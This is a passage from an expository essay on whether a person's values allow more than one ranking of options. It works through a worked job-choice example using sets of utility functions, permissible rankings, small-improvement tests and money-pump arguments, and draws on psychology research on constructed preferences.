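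People can hold values and still find it hard to rank them. Liang and colleagues asked people either to rank ten values by importance or to pick the most and least important from a series of short lists, and then to repeat the task. Most people finished the whole session in less than seven minutes, so their values probably didn't change between the two attempts. Those who ranked the full list were less consistent across attempts than those who picked from short lists. On average, people given short lists never picked two or three of the ten values as either most or least important. This suggests that many people know which values matter most and least to them but have little to report about the order of those in the middle. Forcing them to rank the middle values anyway may cause some of the instability in rankings.

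People's rankings of values can also change with the issue. In their 1996 chapter *The Dynamics of Value Systems*, Clive Seligman and Albert Katz argued that people put together an order of values for the issue at hand rather than carrying a single order from one issue to the next. They had people rank the same list of values both as guiding principles in their lives in general and with a particular issue in mind, such as abortion or the environment, and found that the rankings differed.

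This is weaker evidence against a fixed order of values than it seems. Someone who ranks national security near the top in general will probably rank it near the bottom when she thinks about abortion, because it has little to do with abortion. She hasn't changed her mind about security. It would be stronger evidence if she reversed two values that were equally at stake in both settings. Only one of the 25 experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed tested the idea.

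A more direct source of variation is what people think would serve a value. In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) describe earlier research which found that saving water is a typical example of caring for the environment in Brazil but not in the United Kingdom, where choosing greener transport is typical instead. They argue that a value can motivate someone to take an action only if she believes the action expresses the value. A person who cares about nature will want an electric car if she thinks electric cars are cleaner than petrol cars, and will dislike them if she thinks they do more harm.

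In an online experiment with three trials, 1,724 people read short stories about a choice. The stories described a behaviour neutrally, as serving a certain value, or as working against it. Participants then said whether they thought the behaviour served the value, how they felt about the behaviour, and whether they would do it. In all three trials, beliefs about whether the behaviour served the value strongly affected the link between how much people cared about the value and how they responded. These beliefs also determined the direction of the link, so the same value could draw people towards a behaviour or put them off it.

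The participants only reported intentions about imaginary situations and did not have to act on them. Ponizovskiy and colleagues also point out that values in general have only a modest effect on behaviour. But the random assignment of descriptions makes the result more informative than a comparison between countries, which differ in much more than their beliefs about water.

It is less clear how much of this is leeway in the values themselves. Two people who disagree about whether electric cars pollute disagree about a fact, and at most one of them is right. Other beliefs of this kind are at least partly interpretations, such as the paper's examples "eating meat is murder" and "having a pet is responsible", which measurement alone could not settle. Only differences in interpretation could show that a value itself permits different preferences, and the experiment was not designed to separate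 them from differences in factual belief.

### Making a norm more specific

In a 1990 article called *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, the philosopher Henry Richardson asked how people get from general norms, such as "be honest", to a decision about a particular case. They could deduce the decision from the norms and the facts, but this fails when two norms conflict. They could balance the norms by intuition, but then they can't say much about why one outweighed the other.

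Richardson's alternative is to *specify* the norm, which means making it more definite by adding clauses about who, when, where, how or why. The additions have to be relevant to the original norm, and anything that falls under the narrower norm should still be an instance of the original. The person remains committed to the original norm and can go back to it when a new case comes up.

Ruth's father has died, but her mother asks when he will be home. Ruth might specify honesty towards her mother as "talk truthfully about Dad, and tell her he has died if she asks whether he has". She can then reply that she misses him too, and ask how they met. This more exact idea of what honesty involves here conflicts less with kindness, and Ruth can reach it without calculating how much grief a true statement would justify.

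A sceptic could reply that Ruth is still weighing values, only implicitly. She could have settled on "correct every false belief she has about Dad", which is at least as faithful to honesty. She presumably didn't because it would cause so much distress, which looks like a judgment that the distress outweighs the gain in honesty. Richardson's account is compatible with this. Its advantage over bare intuition is that Ruth ends up with a norm she can state, apply again, and defend to her sister.

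Ruth also has to be able to reject bad specifications. "Be honest except when the truth would embarrass me" is more specific than "be honest", but it is an excuse. Richardson's test is whether a specification coheres with the person's other norms and her judgments about cases. She may revise any of these in light of the others, a process that philosophers following John Rawls call reflective equilibrium. The exception for embarrassment does badly because it has nothing to do with Ruth's reasons for valuing honesty, and she would not accept it from other people. She can test her plan for her mother in the same way, by asking whether she would want her own children to treat her like that if she had dementia.

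This test can rule out many options and still leave more than one. Ruth's sister might share all her values but decide that their mother is entitled to hear the truth every time, followed by an hour of company, and that may fit the sister's other commitments just as well. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who made specification part of their widely used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, accept that reasonable people can specify the same principle in different ways. But the leeway can shrink over time. Once Ruth has answered her mother one way for a month and explained it to the children, she has a reason to be consistent that she didn't have on the first evening.

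### Is honesty already specific?

Edelman would say that Ruth's value was always narrower than the word "honesty", because the word is always short for a more specific policy of attention. One person's honesty means attending to how she feels about each thing under discussion and letting it show, while another's means watching for false impressions a listener might get and heading them off with a disclaimer. People also have a sense of where their policy applies, so those who try to be open with friends may not try it with a stranger asking for directions. There is also evidence of whether someone has a policy, since a person who really has a policy of being vulnerable can list recent opportunities for it, including some she didn't take.

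If this is right, some of the apparent leeway only reflects the observer's ignorance. Suppose Ruth's honesty is the policy about false impressions. Then "He's not here just now" is not a borderline case, because it gives her mother a false impression. Someone who knew only from a survey that Ruth and her sister both value honesty would miss this, and might mistake two definite values for a single vague one.

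But a policy of attention only determines what Ruth notices. She can notice her mother's false belief every evening and still have to decide whether to correct it. Edelman accepts that such policies compete for attention and that nobody can follow them all at once, so something like the problem of weights returns.

Edelman's own example also suggests that the policies are broad. A woman called Janet takes a miserable job to feed her children, and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. To find out whether this value guided her search, Edelman would look at the other options she considered. If it did, she should have found many different ways to take responsibility. A policy that people can follow in many ways can leave them plenty of room for different preferences.

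Another problem with treating "honesty" as mere shorthand for a policy is that giving up the policy could then only make someone less honest. Suppose Ruth's disclaimers start to confuse people and leave them with worse impressions than before. She drops them, speaks more briefly and plainly, and thinks this has made her more honest. Her view makes sense if she was committed to something more general, which the policy served badly. Edelman partly allows for this, because he thinks people adopt such policies when they judge them to be part of something larger, such as a good friendship. But "a good friendship" is itself a broad idea that people can realise in many ways, so his policies look more like specifications of broad values than an alternative to them.

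### Architects and archaeologists

Anyone who helps Ruth think about her choice takes part in the inference, even if they don't mean to. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) gives a reason to expect this when the questions are about money. In a 1979 study, people judged how serious various kinds of death were for society. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000, and another with a loss of $10,000. They answered with a multiplier, where 2 meant twice as serious as the loss.

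The two groups gave almost the same multipliers, when they should have given very different ones. A death caused by alcohol got 0.91 in one group and 0.89 in the other, which implies a social cost of about $910,000 in the first and $8,900 in the second. Across 34 causes of death, the correlation between the groups' average answers was 0.94. People had a fairly consistent idea of which deaths were worse, and by what ratio, but apparently had no sum of money in mind. Gregory and colleagues say there may be other explanations.

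On this view, survey designers should help people construct specific preferences rather than try to uncover ones that already exist. The proposed method starts with what matters to people. For a chemical spill in Lake Michigan, the analyst would meet with three to ten small groups with different interests, such as environmentalists and local businesses, and list what they value, which might include scenery, health, jobs and genetic diversity. Each item gets a concrete measure, such as dead fish per acre of beach. People then score the possible outcomes from 0 to 100 and say how much each item counts. The analyst converts the total into dollars only at the end, using something with a known price, such as a ton of fish.

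The analyst keeps checking people's answers against each other. If someone says that a change in scenery matters twice as much as a change in jobs, and the change in jobs four times as much as a change in fishing, the analyst asks whether scenery really matters eight times as much as fishing. If not, the respondent has to choose which answer to revise. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums on energy policy where members of the West German public did something similar. Their intuitive judgments conflicted substantially with the values they had given in the formal exercise, and they were eager to resolve the conflicts. This is encouraging evidence that people are willing to do this kind of work, but becoming consistent doesn't show what they valued all along, just as it didn't for the traders who learned to avoid reversals.

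An architect also has more power over the result than an archaeologist. Gregory and colleagues would let the analyst exclude legally irrelevant considerations, such as whether a natural accident or a careless company caused the spill, even though many people would care a good deal about that. If groups arrive at different totals, the analyst can also ask whether each would accept small changes that bring it closer to the others. A group whose values leave it some leeway may well agree without betraying them, but the analyst would have chosen the direction of the change.

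Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, propose a "building code" to prevent faults in this kind of work, and note that the rules should depend on the purpose. A pollster who wants to predict a vote, for instance, needs to know what people will think on voting day, and having them reflect carefully for a weekend could make the prediction worse. Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach*, adds that researchers should not only help people give the best answers they can but also work out how definitive those answers are. This requirement would suit almost any purpose. A government that uses people's answers to value a clean river, for example, should know whether they are firm judgments or the best that people could do in twenty minutes.

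### Informed consent

Doctors face the same problem with individual patients, and with much more at stake. *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (MacLean, 2006) treats informed consent as a fundamental part of moral justification. Without it, life-saving surgery would be an assault with a deadly weapon. Today, the doctor usually provides information and advice, and the patient decides. This respects the patient's autonomy and protects the doctor from the charge of imposing an unwanted treatment.

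In an earlier, unpublished paper that Slovic summarises, MacLean argued that this defence fails if patients construct their preferences while the doctor is informing and questioning them. The doctor then helps to shape the patient's preference as well as serve it. MacLean thinks she should shape it consciously and without dominating the patient. He offers no simple rules for this, but thinks the conversation has to be longer and more interactive than usual.

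Suppose a man with slow-growing prostate cancer can have surgery now or wait and have regular tests. Surgery might leave him incontinent or impotent, and waiting means living with a tumour. He may think mostly about getting rid of the tumour if his doctor begins with it, and mostly about keeping his life as it is if she begins with the side effects. She has to begin with something, so she may influence his preference even if she tries to be neutral.

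Even if the patient would still endorse the decision after thinking it over, the doctor may have manipulated him, because a patient whose values permit either treatment could sincerely endorse whichever one he ended up with. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation could begin every consultation with the tumour, say nothing false, and send home satisfied patients whose decisions were compatible with everything they valued. He would still have manipulated them, because he served his own interests by using the room their values left. Fischhoff has a similar worry about advertisers and politicians, who try to get people to convince themselves that they want a particular product or candidate.

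So the difference between help and manipulation must lie partly in how the patient reaches the decision. Slovic, discussing work on decision analysis, says the process should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. A doctor can apply this by asking herself whether she could tell the patient why she is presenting things in this order. The surgeon couldn't do that without spoiling the effect. But openness is not enough, because a patient who is frightened or in awe of his doctor may go along with a bias she has admitted.

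She can also go through the decision twice, starting once with the tumour and once with the side effects. If he gives the same answer both times, she has some reason to think the order didn't produce it. If his answers differ, she should tell him so and give him time. He may realise he had forgotten something important, such as how badly he slept while waiting for the last test result. He may also find that he has forgotten nothing and could accept either treatment. Slovic thinks quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if patients reach them thoughtfully. In that case, the doctor has no better answer to steer him towards.

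## How can a value that permits several rankings be modelled?

A utility function assigns each option a number, so it must rank one of Ruth's two job options above the other or rank them exactly equal. If her values permit either job, all three rankings misdescribe those values. Some economists and philosophers therefore use a set of utility functions or rankings, and count one option as better only if every one ranks it higher.

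### Ruth's choice in numbers

Suppose Ruth scores each job from 0 to 10 for family time and for useful work. The school job (A) gets 8 for family and 3 for usefulness, and the vaccination programme (B) gets 4 and 8. She also has an offer from the accounts department of a hospital an hour's drive away (C), which gets 3 and 5. To combine the scores, she multiplies the family score by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the usefulness score by $1-w$:

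$$A: \; 8w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 5w$$

$$B: \; 4w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 4w$$

$$C: \; 3w + 5(1-w) = 5 - 2w$$

If Ruth's values set a single weight, they would also determine an answer. Suppose instead that they only require a weight between 0.4 and 0.7.

| Weight on family | School (A) | Vaccination (B) | Accounts (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
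| 0.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

A and B tie when $3 + 5w = 8 - 4w$, which gives $w = 5/9$, or about 0.56. B is ahead at lower weights and A at higher ones. Ruth's range includes weights on both sides of the tie, so her values permit her to prefer either job, but not C, which comes last at every weight in the range. C is more useful than the school job, but would overtake it only if the weight on family fell below 2/7, or about 0.29.

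A *permissible ranking* is an ordering compatible with everything a person values. Apart from the tie at exactly 5/9, Ruth has two: A, B, C and B, A, C.

Ruth may have leeway in the scores as well as the weights. If she decides that setting an example to her children is part of caring for her family, the vaccination programme's family score might rise from 4 to 6. The programme would then rank above the school job at every weight in her range. A fuller model would include functions with different scores and different weights.

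### A set of utility functions

Each weight gives Ruth a different utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out a general theory of people whom a set of such functions describes. Their options are lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A job whose hours depend on next year's budget is a lottery in this sense. If $U$ is the set of functions, then

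$$p \succeq q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E_p(u) \geq E_q(u) \text{ for every } u \in U,$$

where $E_p(u)$ is the average value of lottery $p$ according to the function $u$. In words, $p$ is at least as good as $q$ for the person if every function in the set rates it at least as highly. She strictly prefers $p$ if, in addition, at least one function rates it higher.

A stricter rule would count $p$ as better only if every function rates it higher. The two rules can give different answers when some function rates the options equally. Suppose Ruth's range went down to 0, and the school offered a longer summer holiday. This would improve the job at every weight except 0, where family time doesn't count. She prefers the longer holiday by the first rule, but not by the stricter one. In Ruth's actual range, family always counts for something, so both rules give the same answers about her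 three jobs. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies which preferences a set of functions can represent if every function must rate a strictly preferred option higher.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had suggested something like this in 1944, in the book that founded modern utility theory. They conceded that people may not always be able to say which of two options they prefer, and thought that a theory allowing for this would need a utility with many dimensions. They found such a theory less satisfactory and didn't develop it.

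Dubra and colleagues proved that a set of functions can represent a person's preferences whenever those preferences satisfy the standard conditions other than completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. The preferences must be transitive and satisfy *independence*, which means that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, then a coin toss between $p$ and some third lottery is at least as good as the same toss between $q$ and that lottery. *Continuity* means that if one option stays at least as good as another while both change gradually towards some limit, it is still at least as good at the limit. (The proof also assumes that the possible outcomes meet a technical condition, which any finite list of outcomes does.) So Ruth's preferences can be incomplete and still satisfy the other conditions.

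More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. The functions with weights 0.4 and 0.7 are enough to describe Ruth, because every function in between is a weighted average of those two. If both give one job at least as high a score as another, so does every function in between. This makes the calculations easy, but it also means that her preferences depend entirely on the two endpoints of the range.

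One could instead pick a single function, say the one with a weight of 0.5, and use it for every decision. It would never lead Ruth to a choice her values rule out, and it would correctly put C last. But it would also put B above A, and someone who saw only that function couldn't tell that this ranking came from the choice of 0.5 rather than from Ruth's values.

The set also ranks gambles, including some whose ranking philosophers dispute. Suppose a coin toss will decide Ruth's job. In one arrangement, heads gives her A and tails gives her B. In another, heads gives her a slightly better version of B, and tails a slightly better version of A. The second arrangement seems preferable, because it offers better versions of the same jobs with the same chances. But however the coin lands, she doesn't rank the job she gets from the first arrangement below the one she would get from the second, so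 perhaps she may choose the first. Every function in her set ranks the second arrangement higher, because its average value is higher. Francis and Gustafsson defend the same conclusion on other grounds in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

Ruth might also hesitate because she doesn't know how many infections the vaccination programme would prevent. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls this indecisiveness in beliefs and models it with a set of probabilities. It models indecisiveness in tastes with a set of utility functions. Only the set of utility functions represents leeway in Ruth's values.

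### Permissible rankings

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz starts from rankings rather than numbers. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, puts all the preference orderings that are rationally permissible into a class called K and defines relations of value from it:

- One option is *better* than another if every ordering in K ranks it higher.
- Two options are *equally good* if every ordering in K ranks them level.
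- Two options are *on a par* if one ordering in K ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher.
- Two options are *incomparable* if every ordering in K leaves them unranked.

The orderings in K can leave some pairs of options unranked, whereas a utility function ranks every pair. Rabinowicz needs these gaps to distinguish options that people may rank either way from options that nobody should rank. In *Value Relations Revisited* (2012), he accepted that the model was open to several objections and proposed to avoid them by reinterpreting what a preference is.

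Rabinowicz's model describes what is valuable, not what a particular person values. "Permissible" in his model means permissible for anyone familiar with the options, whereas Ruth's permissible rankings have to be compatible with her own commitments. Suppose a colleague of hers has no children, sees little of her relatives and gives family a weight of only 0.1. Using Ruth's scores for the jobs, she would give the accounts job a total of 4.8 and the school job 3.5. If this is a reasonable way to rank the jobs, the school job is not better than the accounts job in Rabinowicz's sense, even though Ruth would betray her values by preferring the accounts job.

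The models can also differ the other way. A vengeful man's values may leave him free to choose between two ways of ruining a rival, while any rational ranking would put both below leaving the rival alone. So someone's values can permit a choice that isn't good. Rabinowicz traces the method of keeping only what several rankings agree on to the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's version, the rankings can reflect different value commitments, which is closer to Ruth's case.

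A choice among three or more options raises another problem. Suppose Ruth turns down the accounts job and a clinic offers her a compromise job that scores 6 for family and 5 for usefulness, for a total of $5 + w$. The vaccination programme beats it at weights below 0.6, and the school beats it at weights above 0.5. So the clinic is never first, but neither of the other jobs beats it at every weight. Rabinowicz would call it *maximal*, because no option is better than it in every permissible ordering, but not *strongly maximal*, because each permissible ordering ranks another option above it. He questions whether anyone could justify choosing such an option.

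His doubt seems reasonable if the scoring is right, because Ruth would be taking a job that no weighting of her values puts first. But the scoring assumes that an extra point for family always counts the same, however much family time she already has, so it can't represent why people like compromises. If the first few evenings at home matter much more to her than the last few, a formula that reflects this could put the clinic first and justify the compromise.

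### The small-improvement test

Ruth's values permit her to choose either job, but the two jobs are not equally good for her. Chang's small-improvement argument shows why. Suppose the school adds a week of summer holiday, which raises its family score from 8 to 8.5. The improved job, A+, has a total of $3 + 5.5w$, so it beats A at every weight in her range. If A and B were equal, A+ should beat B too. But A+ and B tie at $w = 10/19$, or about 0.53, and B is ahead at lower weights, so her values still permit her to prefer either one.

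Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars with someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. The first person will take whichever pot gains an eleventh dollar, but the second may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. A bigger improvement can settle the choice. If the school job scored 6 instead of 3 for useful work, it would beat the vaccination programme at every weight in Ruth's range.

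The test works only if preferences are transitive. Someone who insists that people always have complete preferences could say that Ruth is indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, but prefers A+ to A. The indifferences of the coffee drinker who couldn't taste one more grain of sugar weren't transitive either. But her case depended on a difference too small to notice, whereas Ruth easily notices an extra week of holiday and just doesn't think it settles how much family should count against useful work.

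The test need not show that Ruth has a problem choosing rationally, either. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the conditions under which such arguments reveal incomplete preferences. They suggest that the arguments threaten rational choice only if the preferences are complete. This fits Ruth's case. If her preferences have a gap, she can take either A+ or B, since she prefers neither to the other. If they are complete, she has to explain why her indifferences conflict with her preference for A+ over A. The kind of gap is a separate question. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, describes two standard readings of a similar choice, between becoming a clarinettist and a lawyer, in which the person's preferences are either incomplete or indeterminate.

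The improved school job also shows why it isn't enough to give each option its own range of scores. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed such a model, in which one option is better than another only if its whole range lies higher. Ruth's totals for A run from 5 to 6.5 and those for A+ from 5.2 to 6.85. These ranges overlap, so by Gert's rule A+ isn't better than A, even though A+ is the same job with more holiday.

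Rabinowicz shows that choosing different ranges can't solve this. He imagines a trip to Australia, a trip to South Africa, and the same two trips with a $100 bonus. Each trip is better with the bonus than without it, but neither trip with the bonus is better than the other trip without it. Under Gert's rule, a trip is better with the bonus only if its range with the bonus lies wholly above its range without it. If the bonus is added to the trip whose original range has the higher top, the new range must therefore lie wholly above both original ranges. The rule then makes that trip with the bonus better than the other trip without it, which contradicts the example.

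Comparing both ends of the ranges doesn't work either, because the ranges don't show which totals come from the same weight. If the school's family score rose to 9, its totals would run from 5.4 to 7.2, while the vaccination programme's run from 5.2 to 6.4. The school's range would be higher at both ends, but at a weight of 0.4 the vaccination programme would still score higher, by 6.4 to 5.4. A set of functions or rankings avoids this problem by comparing the jobs at one weight at a time.

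### When context picks the weight

A range of weights doesn't determine which job Ruth will take. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest how context could settle the choice in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of how AI researchers model people. They divide a decision into three stages. First, the person evaluates the options separately by each of her values. Then she *commensurates* the values, working out as far as she can how they trade off in this context. Finally, she decides. In their contrasting example, a person chooses between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom, and may be unable to complete the second stage.

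The first stage gives Ruth's scores, and the second gives a weight. After a weekend with her parents, evenings at home may matter more, and her weight on them might be 0.65. The school job then wins by 6.25 to 5.4. After she visits a ward full of children with measles, her weight might be 0.45, and the vaccination programme wins by 6.2 to 5.25. Her preference has changed but her values have not, because her scores and the range of weights that her values permit are the same on both days.

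This would explain why some choices vary even when people's general values are fairly stable. But Ruth should prefer either of the other jobs to the accounts job whichever weights within her range apply. If a new setting led her to prefer the accounts job to the school job, there would have to be some other explanation, such as a mistake, a change in her values or a range that was wrong from the start.

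But the model doesn't show that this is why people's choices vary. If Ruth's values fixed the weight at 0.6, forgetfulness after the visit to the ward could lead to the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. The experiments are evidence that the gaps exist, but not that people fill them by settling on a weight that suits the context.

### Trading down

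Varying her choices can also leave Ruth worse off. Suppose she has accepted A+, the school job with the longer holiday. The vaccination programme then offers her a job, B, and she switches, as her values permit. Later the school tells her that its post is still open, but without the extra week of holiday. Her values also permit her to prefer this job, A, to B, so she switches back. She started with A+ and now has A, although she prefers A+ to A at every permissible weight.

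Each switch is reasonable at some weight in her range. The first requires a weight below 0.53, and the second a weight above 0.56. No single weight supports both, so she would have avoided the loss by keeping to one weight.

Thornley credits this sequence of trades to Chang. It is less damaging than the sequence that cost the stamp collector thirty cents, because the collector preferred every swap she made, while Ruth could have refused either switch without going against any preference.

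Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that incomplete preferences are still irrational. When the school writes, A+ is no longer available, so in his view Ruth should ignore its loss and consider only the jobs she can still have, which makes the second switch permissible. But if she foresaw both offers, the two switches together are irrational, so the first must be the mistake. He concludes that she should not give up what she has if doing so could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything she prefers.

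This rule of caution would protect Ruth from the trades above, but Gustafsson shows that it can force her into a loss in other cases. Suppose she now has the ordinary school job and knows that she will receive four offers, one at a time. If she accepts one, the rest disappear.

1. The same school job with one day less holiday.
2. The same school job with two days less holiday.
3. The vaccination programme.
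4. The vaccination programme with one day less holiday.

Working backwards, she sees that at the fourth offer she might either keep the school job as it is or take the worse version of the vaccination programme, since she prefers neither to the other. So refusing the third offer could leave her with something worse than the vaccination programme, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to it. The rule therefore tells her to accept the third offer. At the second offer, then, she would be choosing between the school job with two days less holiday and the vaccination programme, and might take either. So refusing the first offer could lose her two days instead of one, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to losing one. The rule therefore tells her to accept the first offer and lose a day, although she could have kept her job as it was by refusing all four.

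On Gustafsson's view, Ruth only needs a procedure that would rank any two jobs if she compared them. Rational people don't need to have a finished ranking of every possible option.

Thornley, who asks whether advanced AI systems must have complete preferences, replies that a person can adopt a policy of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she strictly prefers to it. Under this policy, once Ruth has turned down A+, she may not go back to A. In the sequence of four offers, she can refuse the third because she knows that she won't take the fourth. She can also refuse the first, because refusing it rules out taking the second. So she can refuse all four and keep her job.

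The policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left her with Z, which she likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. She would have had no reason to turn down X, because she would have known that both remaining options were worse.

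Gustafsson would ask why an option that no longer exists should give Ruth less freedom now than her twin, who has the same values but no history with the school. The twin could take A over B without fault.

One answer is that by choosing B over A+, Ruth partly settled how much family should count. She gave it a weight below 0.53, and if she keeps to that, B also beats A. Her twin hasn't settled anything. On this account, Ruth's earlier choice matters because it was a judgment about her values, and she may have good reason to keep to that judgment. It doesn't matter because of the holiday she gave up. But if every choice permanently narrowed her range, she might end up with a single weight and no leeway. Thornley's policy restricts her less, because it only excludes options that are worse than ones she has turned down.

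The objection is also weaker when people can't foresee their offers. Thornley accepts that a loss may then be due to lack of knowledge rather than faulty preferences. If Ruth had no idea that the school would write again, and her sense of what matters most has since shifted, she could reasonably go back. But when she can foresee the sequence of offers, having leeway at each step doesn't make every combination of choices reasonable.

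### Where does the range end?

Ruth's range stops at exactly 0.4 and 0.7, and it is hard to see what in her values could set such exact limits. Suppose the school job slowly becomes more useful while everything else stays the same. When its usefulness score reaches 5.3, Ruth may still prefer the vaccination programme, because at a weight of 0.4 the school's total is 6.38 and the programme's is 6.4. At 5.4, the school's total is 6.44, and preferring the programme would be contrary to her values, even though she could hardly notice the difference between the two scores.

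A person's leeway has sharp ends in this theory because Dubra and colleagues assume that, for any two lotteries, the first either is or is not at least as good as the second for her. If every pair has a definite answer, her leeway can't fade out gradually.

Ruth's firm judgments about other cases could justify some limits on the weight. Suppose she is sure that the school job is at least as good as one that scores 5 on both values. The second job totals 5 at any weight, so $3 + 5w \geq 5$, and the weight on family must be at least 0.4. Suppose she is also sure that the vaccination programme is at least as good as a nearby job that does little good, which scores 7 for family and 1 for usefulness. Then $8 - 4w \geq 1 + 6w$, and the weight can be at most 0.7.

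This bases the limits on what Ruth thinks, but it doesn't make them precise. If she were also sure that the school job was at least as good as one that scored 5.1 on both values, the lower limit would be 0.42. Her confidence probably fades over a series of such comparisons, with no last one that she is sure about. The scores are also rough.

People can also decide on a sharp limit. A council that has to compare dozens of transport projects might agree in advance on the weights it will accept, much as a legislature sets a voting age even though people mature gradually. Ruth could decide to be home at least three evenings a week. Such limits can be useful and fair, but they don't describe what people's values already required.

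Another approach is to give each limit a range of its own, so that the lower one lies somewhere between 0.35 and 0.45. But those numbers are just as exact as the limits they replace. There may be exact limits that Ruth can't discover, or there may be no fact about where the range ends, and the model works equally well on either assumption.

Most of the conclusions about Ruth's jobs don't depend on the exact limits. The accounts job comes last as long as the lower limit is above 2/7. Ruth can prefer either the school or the vaccination programme as long as the range extends to both sides of 5/9, and the small-improvement test works as long as the range also extends below 10/19. A lower limit of 0.35 or 0.5 would give the same results. The limits matter only for offers close to the edge, like the school job with a usefulness score of 5.3, and Ruth shouldn't trust the model for those offers.

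The model replaces one unjustified weight with two limits that are also unjustified, but an error in a limit does less harm than an error in a single weight. With a single weight of 0.5, Ruth should choose the vaccination programme, and with 0.6 she should choose the school. If the lower limit is set at 0.35 instead of 0.4, she may still choose either.

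## Are a person's values unsettled, or only hard to know?

A range of weights from 0.4 to 0.7 can describe two different situations. Ruth's values may allow any weight in that range, or they may fix the weight at exactly 0.6 while she knows only that it lies somewhere in the range. In the second situation, the school job is better for her, and taking the vaccination programme would be an understandable mistake.

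The second description is an *epistemic* view, meaning that Ruth lacks only knowledge. The philosophers John Broome, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang reject it for choices as hard as hers, but disagree about what should replace it. They mostly discuss which option is better rather than what a person values, but their arguments still apply to Ruth if "better" means better by her own values.

### A preference waiting to be found

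The epistemic view can explain why a small improvement doesn't settle a hard choice. Suppose someone has two sealed boxes of coins and no idea which contains more. Adding one coin to the first box won't tell them. Similarly, if Ruth doesn't know which job is better for her, and the difference might be large, she has no reason to think that an extra week of holiday would make up for it.

Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals, developed a version of this view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He wrote that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have coherent preferences all along, but biases can affect what they do in unfamiliar tasks. With enough experience and something at stake,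 their choices come to reflect those preferences. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discuss what this means for surveys that put a price on the environment. If the hypothesis is right, the odd answers would be errors in stating preferences and would not threaten the standard theory of what preferences are like. On this view, Ruth *discovers* her preference if she chooses well.

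Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott explained rational choices by rationality and used psychology only for the rest. Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Kahneman compared this with studying eyesight by explaining only the illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a clue to distance, and the same clue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. A good theory has to explain both the errors and the correct judgments. If the order of Ruth's thoughts can sway her, it may also be why she is consistent when her thoughts come in the same order each time.

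The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argues that psychologists have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, partly by designing experiments that are good at producing the effect. He thinks people also have *inherent preferences*, stable dispositions that exist "even before being tested". One of his examples is the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive remote control unlike anything its buyers had used.

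Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree, but doubt that anyone had a preference about the remote control itself. They think it more likely that people already had a disposition to enjoy lifelike games. In the same way, a child who has never eaten chocolate may like sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. They add that many such dispositions are only preferences for more of something. Someone may always have wanted a faster computer, but she probably works out how much a faster processor is worth to her when she is in the shop. Similarly, Ruth wants more evenings at home and wants to do more good, but she can't work out from these wishes alone how much of one to give up for the other. Ruth could therefore have leeway even if Simonson is right about inherent preferences.

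Kivetz and colleagues also discuss a formula, which Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993, that combines the two kinds of preference:

$$V(x,S) = v(x) + \theta\, g(x,S)$$

Here $v(x)$ is the value of option $x$ to a person regardless of what else is on offer, $g(x,S)$ is the effect of the set of options $S$ in which $x$ appears, and $\theta$ is the weight of that effect. The formula is useful for predicting purchases, but it includes a value $v(x)$ for every option, so an economist who fitted it to Ruth's choices would give her a complete underlying ranking whether or not she had one. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice reflects an inherent or a constructed preference.

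### The starlings

Experiments with animals provide more direct evidence that preferences can exist before any choice. In *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) review their laboratory's work with starlings. The birds learned that pecking at each signal brought food after a fixed delay. In one setting, the delay was 5 seconds for signal A and 10 seconds for signal B. In another, it was 10 seconds for C and 20 seconds for D. The birds always met the signals one at a time, so they never had to choose between them.

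When the researchers later offered B and C together, the starlings preferred C, although both delays were 10 seconds. The birds had remembered the delays correctly, because their pecking peaked at the right moment for each. They seem to have preferred C because it had been the better option in its setting, while B had been the worse option in its own. In another version, C took 14 seconds and D took 28, and the birds were indifferent between B and C.

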